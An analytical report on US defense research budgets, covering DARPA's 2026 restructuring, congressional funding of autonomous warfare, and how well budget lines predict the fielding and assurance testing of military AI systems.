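DARPA renamed two of its offices in 2026. The Multi X Office replaced the Microsystems Technology Office in May, according to DARPA's *MXO Office-wide Innovative Solutions Opening*. In June, DARPA issued a call from the Information Processing Techniques Office, apparently the new name for the Information Innovation Office. DARPA first used the Information Processing Techniques name in the 1960s, so a search for it will also return documents from the earlier office. The R-1 has no rows for DARPA's technical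 offices, so the changes don't break any budget series, but they can break the link between a budget entry and the solicitation that describes the work.

### How to keep a series intact

The component's name is usually the most reliable thing to match, because DARPA can give a program a new element number without renaming it. If the name is missing, the description is the next best evidence, and a distinctive technical goal is stronger evidence than general words like "trusted" or "robust". Element numbers come last, but after the September 2026 order some lines may keep their numbers while their titles change, and for those lines the number will be the better guide.

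When work moves to a new program element, as it did at DARPA, the analyst needs the exhibits for both the old and new elements from the same budget book. An R-2A normally shows three years side by side, but Forecast International's table shows zeros for DAT-01 in fiscal 2024 and 2025, so someone who downloads only the new element's exhibit will think the work began in 2026. The old element's exhibit has the earlier funding, and should also have the transfer notes and the reason the funding fell to zero.

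Support costs are another possible source of error. Emerging Opportunities has a separate project, EMR-07, for contractor services, security, equipment and program management. If DARPA used to spread these costs across its research programs, each program's figure would fall in 2026 without any cut to the research.

Some matches will stay uncertain, and it is better to report a range than to guess. Suppose a program had $20 million in 2025. In 2026, one entry has the same name and $12 million, and another has a similar description and $10 million. The program's 2026 funding is between $12 million and $22 million, a change of anywhere from a 40 percent cut to a 10 percent rise. An analyst who gave only the lower figure would be reporting a cut that may not have happened.

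A log of these decisions should record the old and new entries, the evidence for the match, and any alternative the analyst rejected. Without this log, nobody can correct the series when a later budget book settles a doubtful match.

### AI Quantified across the 2026 break

Using public summaries, this method can only tentatively trace AI Quantified, DARPA's program on mathematical guarantees of AI capability. Earlier work of this kind most plausibly fell under CCS-02, a mathematics and computer science project in DARPA's old basic research element. The new element has a project on the same subject, EMR-01, which includes "AI assurance" work that may be AI Quantified. HigherGov also lists "trusted algorithmic decision-making" under EMR-01, but that is a weaker match.

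| Question | Log entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the parent element? | Merged into 0601122E in FY2026 | High |
| Which project took over the work? | CCS-02 to EMR-01 | Fairly high |
| Which component is AI Quantified? | Probably "AI assurance" | Moderate |
| How much did DARPA request for FY2026? | Missing | – |

The last entry has to be "missing", because a zero would mean that DARPA had stopped the program. DARPA's R-2A for EMR-01 should show whether it did.

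The parent elements do show whether the wider budget around the program was shrinking. Regular funding for DARPA's basic research fell from $382.3 million in fiscal 2025 to $345.1 million in 2026, and the 2027 request is $387.6 million. Basic research funding did not collapse, but AI Quantified could have grown, shrunk or ended within those totals.

### Are broad budget lines worth the loss of detail?

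The case for broad budget lines starts with the rules on reprogramming, which means using money for a different purpose after Congress has appropriated it. For fiscal 2026, Congress set the R&D threshold at $15 million, according to the explanatory statement on the Senate Appropriations Committee website. Above that, DoD needs the defense committees' approval. Its *FY 2026 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* lists the starting amounts for measuring these changes.

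Suppose DARPA wants to move $20 million from computing research to electronics research. When the two were in separate elements, this rule would have required approval. If both are now in Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics, DARPA can probably move the money without approval. This flexibility helps research, where a promising result or a failed experiment can upset a plan DARPA wrote two years earlier. It could also help assurance if someone discovers a new kind of attack on AI mid-year.

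The same flexibility lets DARPA take money away from assurance without asking Congress. The two largest new elements account for 67 percent of DARPA's regular research request for fiscal 2026, compared with 38 percent for the two largest before the restructuring. Congress therefore votes on much bigger blocks, and a whole assurance program could disappear from one without noticeably changing its total.

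Congress has still made its own choices when budget lines are broad. For fiscal 2026 it gave Advanced Complex Systems 25 percent less than DARPA requested, and Warfighting Performance 11 percent more in regular funds. It seems to have been less willing to accept a broader change to the Army's budget. DoD requested $690.3 million for the Army under a new, ninth budget activity called agile portfolio management. The fiscal 2027 list doesn't include that activity, even in the column for enacted 2026 funds, so Congress probably put any money it approved under the existing headings.

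The size of an element matters less to outside readers than what DARPA publishes about the work inside it. An element of $1.3 billion can still have a description and a figure for every component. Readers lose more because the five-year forecasts stop at the project level and because the old and new exhibits are hard to match. DARPA could fix much of the second problem by publishing its own crosswalk, with each unclassified component's old and new numbers and its funding in both. It must already have most of that information, because it had to decide where each program would go.

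## How much of a request becomes money spent?

DARPA's main basic research element ended fiscal 2018 with only 7 percent less than DoD had requested. Requests that rely on mandatory funds are much less certain. For fiscal 2027, DoD requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and the appropriations committees have proposed between $1 billion and about $4 billion.

### From plan to contract

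| Step | What happens | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year plan | DoD projects its funding needs for later years | Forecast columns in the R-2 and R-2A |
| Request | The President asks Congress for one year's money | R-1 and R-2 |
| Committee marks | House and Senate committees propose their own amounts | Bills, with committee reports or explanatory statements |
| Enacted law | Congress agrees on one set of amounts | Appropriations act and joint explanatory statement |
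| Baseline | DoD lists the starting amount for each line | DD 1414 |
| Reprogramming | DoD moves money to a different purpose | DD 1415 for requests to Congress, DD 1416 for updated totals |
| Obligation | DoD commits the money, usually in a contract | SF 133 reports for whole accounts, USAspending for contracts |

The joint explanatory statement for the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* gives language in the earlier House and Senate committee reports the same weight as its own, unless it contradicts them. Anyone looking for an instruction about AI testing therefore has to check all three documents, even after the law passes.

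The public record is weakest for the last step. The R-1's "actuals" column shows total obligational authority, which is the amount DoD was allowed to commit, not the amount it spent. R&D money normally stays available for two years, so DoD could still be signing contracts with fiscal 2025 funds when it published the "actual" figures for that year in April 2026. SF 133 reports cover obligations, but only for whole accounts. No regular public document gives the amount obligated for a single component such as Assured Autonomy.

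The change summary in an R-2 explains much of the difference between the request and the "actual" figure. For fiscal 2018, DoD requested $432.3 million for Defense Research Sciences, DARPA's main basic research element. Congress cut $14.5 million through general reductions, $11.8 million went to small-business research programs, and $2.6 million was reprogrammed, leaving $403.4 million for the element.

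Some lines gain money after Congress has acted. DARPA's 13 old research lines had $4,018 million in enacted funds for fiscal 2025 and $4,140 million in the later "actuals" column of the Department of War list. The two basic research lines among them fell from $382 million to $366 million. Reprogramming is the most likely reason for the overall gain, since the usual transfer to small-business research would have reduced the total.

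Congress sometimes refuses to let DoD move money. In June 2026 the House mostly backed $1.5 billion in White House funding moves for the radar aircraft E-7 Wedgetail (Novelly, 2026, *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*). The House accepted a shift of classified Air Force funds but blocked a withdrawal from the Navy.

The baseline for reprogramming funds can come late. The Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2025) took effect on October 1, 2024, but DoD did not produce it until April 2025, more than halfway through the fiscal year. Congress had funded that entire year through a continuing resolution, which the Senate Appropriations Committee describes as a first for the military.

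### How good are the forecasts?

DARPA's February 2018 budget book has forecasts for fiscal 2020, and its March 2019 book has the actual request for that year. The table compares them for Defense Research Sciences, in millions of dollars.

| Project | Forecast for 2020 | Request for 2020 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math and computer sciences (CCS-02) | 181.3 | 220.8 | +22% |
| Cyber sciences | 0 | 0 | – |
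| Electronic sciences | 35.8 | 43.3 | +21% |
| Beyond scaling sciences | 55.9 | 47.0 | −16% |
| Materials sciences | 83.8 | 63.4 | −24% |
| Transformative sciences | 57.2 | 57.7 | +1% |
| **Whole element** | **414.0** | **432.3** | **+4%** |

The forecast for the whole element was close because the overestimates and underestimates for individual projects mostly canceled out. Forecasts for four of the five funded projects were off by at least 16 percent. The absolute errors add up to $76.9 million, or 19 percent of the forecast total.

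Some forecast errors cancel by chance. If an element has n projects of equal size, each with an independent error of about s percent, the error for the whole element is typically about s/√n percent. Five projects with 20 percent errors would give an error of about 9 percent. The error for DARPA's element was smaller than that, probably because the agency was dividing a fairly stable total, so giving more to one project meant giving less to another.

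After Congress acted on the fiscal 2019 request, the whole element again changed very little ($0.6 million), while CCS-02 rose 18 percent, from $160.2 million to $188.6 million. Congress had added $15 million to the project for AI research.

Both budget books list the same six projects, so DARPA did not merge any of them into CCS-02 between one book and the next. Such a merger could have made the CCS-02 forecast look worse than it was. DARPA had moved some electronics programs out of CCS-02 a year earlier, but the 2018 forecast already reflects that change. DARPA attributes the higher 2020 request for the element to an expansion of AI work. A smaller program could still have moved between projects, and only a comparison of every component would rule that out.

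The 2020 request for DARPA's applied AI project, IT-04, was even further from its forecast, at 77 percent above it. Both forecasts came before DARPA expanded its AI research, so they are better evidence of its plans in early 2018 than of what it later wanted to spend.

This test is impossible for a single assurance program because forecasts stop at the project level. An analyst can still compare a component's request with the figure for the same year in the next year's budget book. For fiscal 2019, DARPA requested $18.6 million for World Modelers, a program on predicting food and water crises. A year later, it listed the 2019 figure as $16.0 million, 14 percent less.

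### A gap in the fiscal 2026 books

The fiscal 2027 books include forecasts again, at least in the Joint Staff (2026) exhibits, where they cover 2028 to 2031. According to the same exhibits, the President's fiscal 2026 budget submission had no projections for 2027. That wording refers to the whole submission, so DARPA's 2026 book probably lacks them too.

For fiscal 2027, the most recent forecasts are in the fiscal 2025 books. Those books do not cover DARPA's eight new research elements, which first appeared in 2026, so nobody can test forecasts for them until the fiscal 2028 books come out.

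The gap also makes the change summaries misleading. The 2027 request for a small line on joint military experiments is $12.3 million, a 10 percent cut from $13.7 million in 2026. The line looks like a new program in the Joint Staff exhibit because the previous plan for 2027 is given as zero and the adjustment as plus $12.3 million.

### What mandatory funds do to the record

The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $350 billion in mandatory funds for fiscal 2027, on top of $1.1 trillion in regular funds. The mandatory funds would come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by simple majority.

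The fiscal 2026 results were quite different for the two kinds of money. The figures cover all RDT&E, in billions of dollars. The requests come from the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget*, and the later figures come from the Department of War list.

| | Request | Later figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular funds | 142.0 | 144.9 enacted | +2% |
| Mandatory funds | 37.1 | 65.5 in DoD's spending plan | +77% |

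Mandatory funds can turn an apparent cut in the regular bill into an increase. Alpha-1, DoD's program for shared AI infrastructure, received 10 percent less in regular funds than DoD had requested for 2026. The spending plan then added $250 million in mandatory funds, which brought the program's total to 46 percent above the regular request.

The Department of War list includes $963 million in mandatory funds for test technology and the joint test network in 2026. It includes none for the operational test appropriation, for which the department had sought $98 million.

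Jules Hurst, DoD's acting comptroller, gave reporters three reasons for putting important programs in the mandatory request, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). DoD gets more freedom over when to obligate the money, some of the increases are meant to be one-time, and some of the technology is changing quickly.

The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee disagrees. It argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that companies and the military need predictable annual funding. It also objects that DoD had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed. The slow pace does not prove waste, since it could partly reflect the flexibility Hurst wanted. But it means that a large figure in the 2026 column may correspond to contracts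 that DoD signs much later or never.

For assurance, one-time money is better suited to building a test range than to employing evaluators, whose salaries continue every year.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era effort to acquire thousands of cheap drones. Its R-1 line, PE 0604539D8Z, has a fiscal 2027 request of $1,000.0 million in regular funds and $53,599.7 million in mandatory funds.

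The 2026 figure is $225.9 million, and the totals in the Department of War list add up only if all of it came from the 2025 reconciliation law. The group therefore had no regular appropriation of its own in 2026.

Breaking Defense calculates the increase at 24,070 percent, but this exaggerates the growth in drone spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, operations, training and sustainment. Other budget lines funded some of that work in 2026. For example, a separate line for developing unmanned systems had $1 billion in mandatory funds that year, but DoD is requesting only $37 million for it in 2027. DoD also calls the $53.6 billion a multi-year investment, so it may not plan to spend it all in 2027.

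The overview divides the mandatory money into five parts.

| Part | Billions of dollars | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial signal | 16.9 | Buying unmanned systems for use in the air, at sea and on land |
| Counter-unmanned systems | 14.4 | Protecting more than 250 sites from drones |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Supplying autonomous forces under attack |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software and controls that let machines work together |
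| Force generation | 4.3 | Personnel, training and exercises |

Much of this sum is not research in the ordinary sense, even though all of it is in an R&D line. It makes up 16 percent of the fiscal 2027 RDT&E request, so including it can badly distort any estimate of the share of research money that goes to assurance.

None of the five parts is for assurance or testing. The closest is collaborative autonomy, which includes "parallel development and test activities" for interfaces and mission control. That work could produce useful evidence about how groups of machines behave. The overview gives no separate sum for it, so we can't identify any assurance money in the $53.6 billion, and the real amount is unknown. DoD says more information about the drone request is available at a higher classification.

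The document's brevity does not fully explain the omission. In the section on Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system, the Department of War lists "rigorous, realistic testing and evaluation of all system components" as part of what the money is for. It makes no similar commitment for autonomous systems or for the $46 billion it requests for AI computing infrastructure.

A full set of exhibits for the group might not settle the question either. The military's counter-drone task force has a separate $580.3 million request for 2027, and its plans include testing, demonstrations and operational assessments. The Joint Staff's R-3 exhibit puts the entire sum under "Product Development" and lists both the performer and the location as "Various".

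### What Congress did with the request

The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for the group, exactly the amount of the regular request. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reports that none of the congressional spending bills written by August 2026 relied on reconciliation money. The House committee's amount is 98 percent below DoD's full request. Its bill also leaves out $17.1 billion in mandatory funds for Golden Dome, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, so autonomy was not singled out.

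The Senate Appropriations Committee went further in November 2026. According to its *Defense, 2027*, it moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into regular funds, including an "additional" $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. If that $3 billion is on top of the $1 billion regular request, the group would get $4 billion, or 7 percent of what DoD requested.

Even that money may be hard to find later, because the committee spread its drone and counter-drone funds across the military services, according to its summary. Some of the $3 billion could therefore end up outside the group's own budget line. The summary does not mention testing or assurance in connection with the group.

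The committee put $9.4 billion of Golden Dome's mandatory request into regular funds, about 55 percent, compared with 6 percent for the autonomy group. But Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that the committee warned that relying on reconciliation threatens Golden Dome's success.

The extra money for some programs leaves less for others. The committee's total for the defense bill is almost the same as the regular request, and its $203 billion for R&D is about 7 percent below the regular R&D request in the R-1. A research program can therefore lose money even if DoD requested no mandatory funds for it.

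The rest of the group's money depends on a new reconciliation law. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators were already doubtful about one in June. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, so Republicans have only until early January to pass one without Democratic votes.

### The fiscal 2027 bills in early December 2026

Neither the defense authorization bill nor the appropriations bill appears to have become law since the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed them in early September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is a draft dated November 15, prepared for the meeting where the committee amends the bill and votes on it. The full Senate then has to pass a bill and agree on a final text with the House.

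Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, so without a full-year law DoD needs a continuing resolution to keep operating normally. Continuing resolutions usually hold programs near the previous year's funding rate and block new ones. The Senate Appropriations Committee points out that they do not extend programs funded through reconciliation. This particularly affects the autonomous warfare group, which had no regular 2026 funding to continue. Unless Congress makes an exception or DoD moves money from elsewhere, the group will have only what remains of its $225.9 million.

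## How well do budget lines predict what is deployed?

A budget line for AI assurance research is good evidence that somebody will do the work, but weak evidence that the military will use the result. Budget lines also give little warning of new AI systems. Project Maven, the Replicator drones and DoD's department-wide chatbot all reached users less than two years after an outsider could first have noticed them in a budget document.

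### Defining the forecast

Suppose the budget books for year t describe n research efforts, and d of them lead to a product in military use by the end of year t + 5. The forward rate, d/n, is the chance that a research effort leads to use. If the military starts using m new AI systems over the same period, including those d products, the backward rate, d/m, is the share of new systems that a reader of the budget books could have anticipated.

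If 20 of an agency's 100 research efforts lead to products in use, the forward rate is 20 percent. If those products are among 50 new systems the agency deploys, the backward rate is 40 percent, because 20 of the 50 came from the research efforts. The two rates are equivalent to precision and recall in a keyword search. An agency could have a high forward rate and still buy most of its AI elsewhere, in which case its research budget would not predict most of what it deploys.

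"Use" should mean that a military organization relies on the product outside a trial. Assurance research needs a slightly different rule because its product is often a test method, which counts as used if somebody has tested a real military system with it. If a program office dropped an unreliable model because of a tool's results, the tool would be a success even though nothing was deployed.

DoD does not publish either rate for AI. The closest substitutes are transition rates, which measure how often research results pass to an organization that will develop, buy or use them.

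### What the transition rates measure

GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) reviewed DARPA's record from fiscal 2010 to 2014, when the agency successfully completed 150 programs. GAO could not give a reliable transition rate because DARPA had defined and assessed its results inconsistently. In one case, DARPA counted research on keeping algae and barnacles off ships as a transition because the work went on to further development, but GAO did not because the funding had ended, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015).

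GAO also studied a random sample of ten DARPA programs and found four factors that helped them succeed. Military or commercial demand and a link to one of DARPA's lasting interests were usually evident at the start. Working with future partners and meeting clear technical goals appeared later.

A budget reader can look for the first two factors, lasting interest and demand, in a new line. Research on guarantees for learning systems has drawn lasting interest, since DARPA has returned to the subject several times. Demand is harder to judge, because a program office under pressure to field a drone may not want a tool whose findings could delay it.

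Several other studies give rates. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001) traced 18 DARPA efforts that began in fiscal 1991. Four GAO reports mostly cover programs that try to move nearly finished technology into service: *Defense Technology Development* (2005), a 2015 review of the Rapid Innovation Program, *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) and *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026).

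| Work covered | Period | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA new starts | Begun FY1991, traced to 2001 | Adoption in a fielded system or major development program | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Three quick-transition programs | Funded FY2003–2004 | Full capability provided to users | 4 of 11 completed projects (36%) |
| Rapid Innovation Program | Completed July 2014 | Handover to an acquisition program or other user | 50% of 44 projects |
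| Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) | Agreements from FY2016–2023 | Production award or contract | 51% of projects with a completed prototype |
| Prototyping programs of DoD's research and engineering office | FY2023 | Transfer to a military department's program of record | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| The same office | FY2024 | The same | 11 of 14 (79%) |

Only the study in the first row follows a group of new DARPA efforts from their start, so it comes closest to answering the forecasting question. But Richardson's team followed them for up to ten years and counted adoption by a development program, even though such a program might never field anything. DARPA also paid for the study. With only 18 efforts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 44 to 84 percent.

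The result surprised Richardson because industry data suggested a rate of 18 to 25 percent for comparable commercial projects. The rate may have been higher partly because nine of the 18 efforts either aimed to insert a technology into existing systems or shared costs with industry. Without those nine, the rate falls to 56 percent.

Eleven of the 12 products that succeeded had at least reached a prototype demonstration in realistic conditions. A basic research program on assurance, such as CLARA, stops well before that point, so 67 percent is probably too optimistic a forecast for it.

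### How loose definitions raise the rate

A transition rate can rise without more technology reaching soldiers if an agency counts more outcomes as success. In March 2013, GAO found that DoD's transition programs reported an average historical rate of more than 70 percent. About a quarter of the projects had gone to organizations such as test centers for further development. If those projects were a quarter of the reported successes, the rate of transition to acquisition programs and direct users would be closer to 53 percent. Most of the programs did not track what happened to projects after transition.

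DoD broadened its definition of transition in August 2022. A joint memo from three under secretaries recognized that transition could also mean fielding a new capability or transferring technology for use by industry or another government agency. This is a reasonable way to credit research with wide benefits, but it means a DARPA tool can count as a success when a private company adopts it, even if no military unit does.

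The research and engineering office reports high transition rates, but its definitions don't cover every outcome. It defines a transition as the transfer of a prototype to a program of record (an established acquisition program). It defines "no transition" as a prototype that failed to meet its technical goals or inform a military program. A prototype that taught a program office something useful but went no further fits neither definition. GAO presents the office's figures without showing how many such prototypes there were.

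The choice of denominator can matter even more. DIU made 450 prototype agreements over fiscal 2016 to 2023, and 62 of them, or 14 percent, led to production. DIU reports a rate of 51 percent, but it counts projects rather than agreements and leaves out every project that had not completed a prototype. The 14 percent figure is too low, because some of the 450 agreements were unfinished and several companies often worked on the same problem. For the three programs in the 2005 report, counting all 68 funded projects instead of the 11 completed ones cuts the rate from 36 to 6 percent, though most of the 68 had not finished.

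Poor records can have the opposite effect. When Richardson's team searched closely for the fiscal 1991 results, it found that its earlier list had missed half of the transitions. DoD set up a group to track transitions in February 2024, but an official told GAO that its data collection captures only 70 to 80 percent of the military departments' technology projects. If the data covered 75 of 100 projects and 60 of those 75 transitioned, the reported rate would be 80 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60 to 85 percent.

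### Forward: three assurance programs from fiscal 2020

Fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025, so the five-year test now covers the fiscal 2020 budget books. Those books included Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy and GARD (DARPA's program on deceptive inputs). A tally of three programs is illustrative, but too small to establish a rate.

GARD has the best public record. Its researchers produced a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox, a dataset for comparing defenses, and training materials, according to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*. The released evaluation tools include a set of ordinary defenses from Google Research nicknamed "test dummies" (DARPA, 2021). Developers had often believed that a defense worked against many attacks, then found that a slight variation defeated it. The tools were meant to expose that mistake earlier.

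In March 2024, DARPA official Matt Turek said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to CDAO, DoD's central AI office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) also reports a budget request of $10 million for the program in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. The budget books had correctly forecast a handover in fiscal 2024.

Turek said that working through CDAO might spread the tools across DoD, but he did not name any system tested with them. Two years earlier, DoD's operational test office (DOT&E) had published a short profile of the program, *GARD* (2022). The profile suggests that testers were interested in the program, but it is not evidence that they used the tools.

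Some of this work became part of CDAO's shared test tools. IBM adapted a GARD-supported toolbox for use in JATIC, the office's software for testing machine learning models. JATIC also includes software, taken from Explainable AI's open-source toolkit, that highlights the parts of an image that affected a model's decision. Assured Autonomy produced research software for verifying neural networks, as well as demonstrations such as Boeing's work on steering a taxiing aircraft by camera.

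| Program | What it produced | Military recipient | Use on a named military system by the end of FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Open-source explanation toolkit | CDAO, for part of the toolkit | Not established |
| Assured Autonomy | Verification software and demonstrations | Not established | Not established |
| GARD | Defenses, testbed, toolbox, dataset and training materials | CDAO, for some tools | Not established |

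The score is three out of three if success means producing reusable tools, two if a military office must have received them, and zero if someone must have documented their use on a named system.

Zero out of three is weak evidence of failure. If each program had a 63 percent chance of reaching documented use, all three would still fail to reach it about 5 percent of the time. Where use is "not established," military testers may still be using the tools and keeping the results private, since a list of the inputs that fool a drone would help an enemy.

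### Backward: three systems in use

The backward tally starts with systems that DoD put into use and looks for the earliest sign of them in the budget. It is also illustrative, and it overrepresents surprises because new initiatives attract more attention than slow upgrades.

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Military analysts were using its software by that December. The fiscal 2017 budget books had come out more than a year before Maven existed. The fiscal 2018 books came out in May 2017, so readers could have learned of Maven from them at most seven months before analysts were using it. Congress did not pass full-year defense appropriations for 2018 until the following March, so DoD must have started Maven with money from existing lines.

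DoD gave the public more notice of Replicator than of Maven, but not through a budget book. It announced Replicator on August 28, 2023, with the goal of fielding thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The fiscal 2024 budget books were already out. An early sign in the budget record was a reprogramming request that DoD sent to Congress on January 31, 2024, reported in Defense Daily's *Congress Considering DoD Reprogramming to Ramp Up, Accelerate Replicator*. By May, DoD had disclosed about $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). Some of the drones may have had earlier budget lines under their own names.

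That money was a good sign that drones were coming, but it didn't predict well how many would arrive. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase of Replicator at DIU, said his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the summer of 2025. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) also quotes him as saying that thousands more were on contract. The Washington Times (2025) also concluded that DoD had fielded only hundreds, though the exact number is classified.

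Officials with far better information than any budget reader were too optimistic about Replicator. In December 2024, DIU's deputy director, Aditi Kumar, said the initiative was in good shape to provide "multiple thousands" of systems within eight months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. In June 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still telling Congress that it had made "enormous strides" toward that goal, Responsible Statecraft reports. WJBC, a radio station relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, lists software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays among the setbacks.

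In December 2025, DoD opened GenAI.mil, a department-wide chatbot service that began with Google's Gemini. The closest sign of it in the R-1 was a new software line, Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities, in the fiscal 2026 request six months earlier. The line's title does not mention a chatbot, and it is unclear whether the line paid for the service. Its regular funding could not have paid for the launch, because Congress had not yet passed the full-year defense appropriations act for 2026.

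| System | Earliest likely budget sign | Delivery or use | Maximum warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | FY2018 books, May 2017 | December 2017 | 7 months |
| Replicator | Reprogramming request, January 2024 | Hundreds of drones by summer 2025 | About 18 months |
| GenAI.mil | General software line, June 2025 | December 2025 | 6 months |

None of the three had a budget line under its own name five years before use. The budget books would do much better in a tally of submarines or missiles, because those programs take many years and have their own lines throughout. Even some commercial technology moves slowly enough to follow. DIU completed two prototypes of a small undersea vehicle in 2019, and the Navy moved one of them to a production contract only in 2023.

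### Why a budget reader misses systems

Some systems are missing from the public record because DoD classifies them. An AI system funded through a classified budget line could enter service without any public description. Secrecy also distorts the forward rate. Richardson estimated from interviews that DARPA made about one classified transition every two years, but left these out of the totals.

In other cases the money is public but in a different organization's budget. DIU's prototype agreements from fiscal 2016 to 2023 involved about $1.7 billion, but the military organizations that worked with DIU supplied more than 90 percent of it, so that share was not in DIU's own budget lines. Congress can also create a line that was not in the budget request, as it did in fiscal 2024 with $589.4 million for DIU to field technology.

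Commercial AI is especially easy to miss in R&D budgets. A military office can pay for a chatbot from operation and maintenance funds, as it would for any other software subscription, and DoD justifies those funds outside the R&D books. DIU also uses other transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts generally exempt from federal procurement rules. If DIU awards a prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds, DoD can award a production contract without another competition.

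Sometimes the military starts using a prototype before anyone orders production, so a count of production contracts leaves out some systems already in use. For example, DIU's Harmonious Rook project uses commercial data and AI to detect interference with satellite navigation. Officials told GAO that three of its four prototypes were supporting operations in several organizations by November 2024.

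DoD's regular budget process is also slow compared with AI development. GAO found that a project can take almost two years to go from proposal to funding. Research offices therefore proposed many of their fiscal 2023 projects around late 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those proposals could have covered language models in general, but not ChatGPT itself. DIU's competitive awards were much faster, averaging about 172 days, though they missed its 90-day target.

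Policy reversals cause the opposite error, where a visible program leads to less than its funding suggested. DoD created the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve in 2021 to test new technology that several services could use together. The research and engineering office reported that 19 of its 23 projects transitioned in fiscal 2023, but DoD proposed canceling the program two years later because it was no longer a priority. Existing projects could continue, but an analyst who used the success rate to predict new ones would have been wrong.

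Good technology can also stall because no service wants to pay for it. Officials told GAO that combatant commands, which run military operations, had asked for technology that was ready but missing from the services' budgets. They said the Joint Fires Network, for example, had lacked investment because it was unclear which service should lead it. A research budget line can accurately describe a useful project without showing who will buy the result.

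### Earlier and later signals

Other public records can fill some of these gaps.

| Signal | Example | Timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program announcement or solicitation | GARD, February 2019 | About a month before the FY2020 book | The work may fail or change |
| Reprogramming request | Replicator, January 2024 | Five months after the announcement | Congress may refuse it |
| Contract award | SABER, February 2026 | 11 months after the solicitation | The public description may be very short |
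| Competition result | Drone Dominance, September 2026 | Shortly before a planned purchase | Companies may deliver late |
| Use-case inventory | Civilian agencies' annual lists | Usually after use has begun | DoD is exempt from listing individual uses |

A solicitation is often the best early source for the technical content of assurance research. DARPA (2019) announced GARD on February 6 and explained that existing defenses protected against specific, predefined attacks. The budget book came out only a month later but contained less detail about the work. It is more useful in later years, when its annual figures show whether DARPA is still funding the program.

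Contract awards come later than budget lines and are stronger evidence of real activity. DIU aims to complete a prototype in 12 to 24 months, so an award would give one to two years' notice of a result. Including the average wait for an award, the prototype would be finished about 18 to 30 months after the company's proposal. The decision to buy could take much longer.

Competition results can be even more specific. In September 2026, DoD announced the top performers in the second "Gauntlet" of its Drone Dominance Program, which aims to buy large numbers of small drones. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that DoD plans to buy about 60,000 drones from those companies. Budget lines rarely identify both a supplier and a quantity so clearly. After Replicator, though, a plan to buy thousands of drones does not reliably predict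 how many will arrive on time.

An official inventory of AI uses would be the best check on all these signals, because it would record what organizations use. The White House budget office requires civilian agencies to publish one each year but exempts DoD. DoD's 2021 inventory of AI projects is a poor substitute. It came mainly from budget data, so it cannot independently confirm that a system reached users.

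For a research program, the solicitation describes the problem and the budget book shows how long the funding lasts. A commercial product is likely to appear in contract notices and official announcements before it appears in any useful line of the R&D books. None of these records replaces a statement from the military organization that uses the system.

### Predicting assurance as well as deployment

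A forecast that DoD will deploy a system is different from a forecast that it will deploy the system with good evidence of reliability. The chance of deployment with such evidence is the chance of deployment multiplied by the chance that the evidence exists if DoD deploys the system. If deployment is 60 percent likely, and the evidence is 25 percent likely to exist if deployment happens, the chance of both is 15 percent.

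Large procurement requests mostly affect the first number. DARPA's assurance programs could raise the second, but only if somebody applies their methods to the system in question. GARD's transfer to CDAO made its tools easier for program offices to find, but it didn't require an office buying drones to use them or to delay a purchase if the results were bad.

A public R&D line for a commercial chatbot would help an outsider predict its deployment, but would reveal little about its reliability in military work unless the budget description included a test plan. The supplier may have tested the model thoroughly for ordinary customers, and those tests are useful evidence, but military users may ask it to summarize intelligence or draft plans under conditions the supplier never tested.

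The DoD office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A budget that funded all ten positions would have made oversight look stronger than it was. The staff cuts at the operational test office are a similar warning sign.

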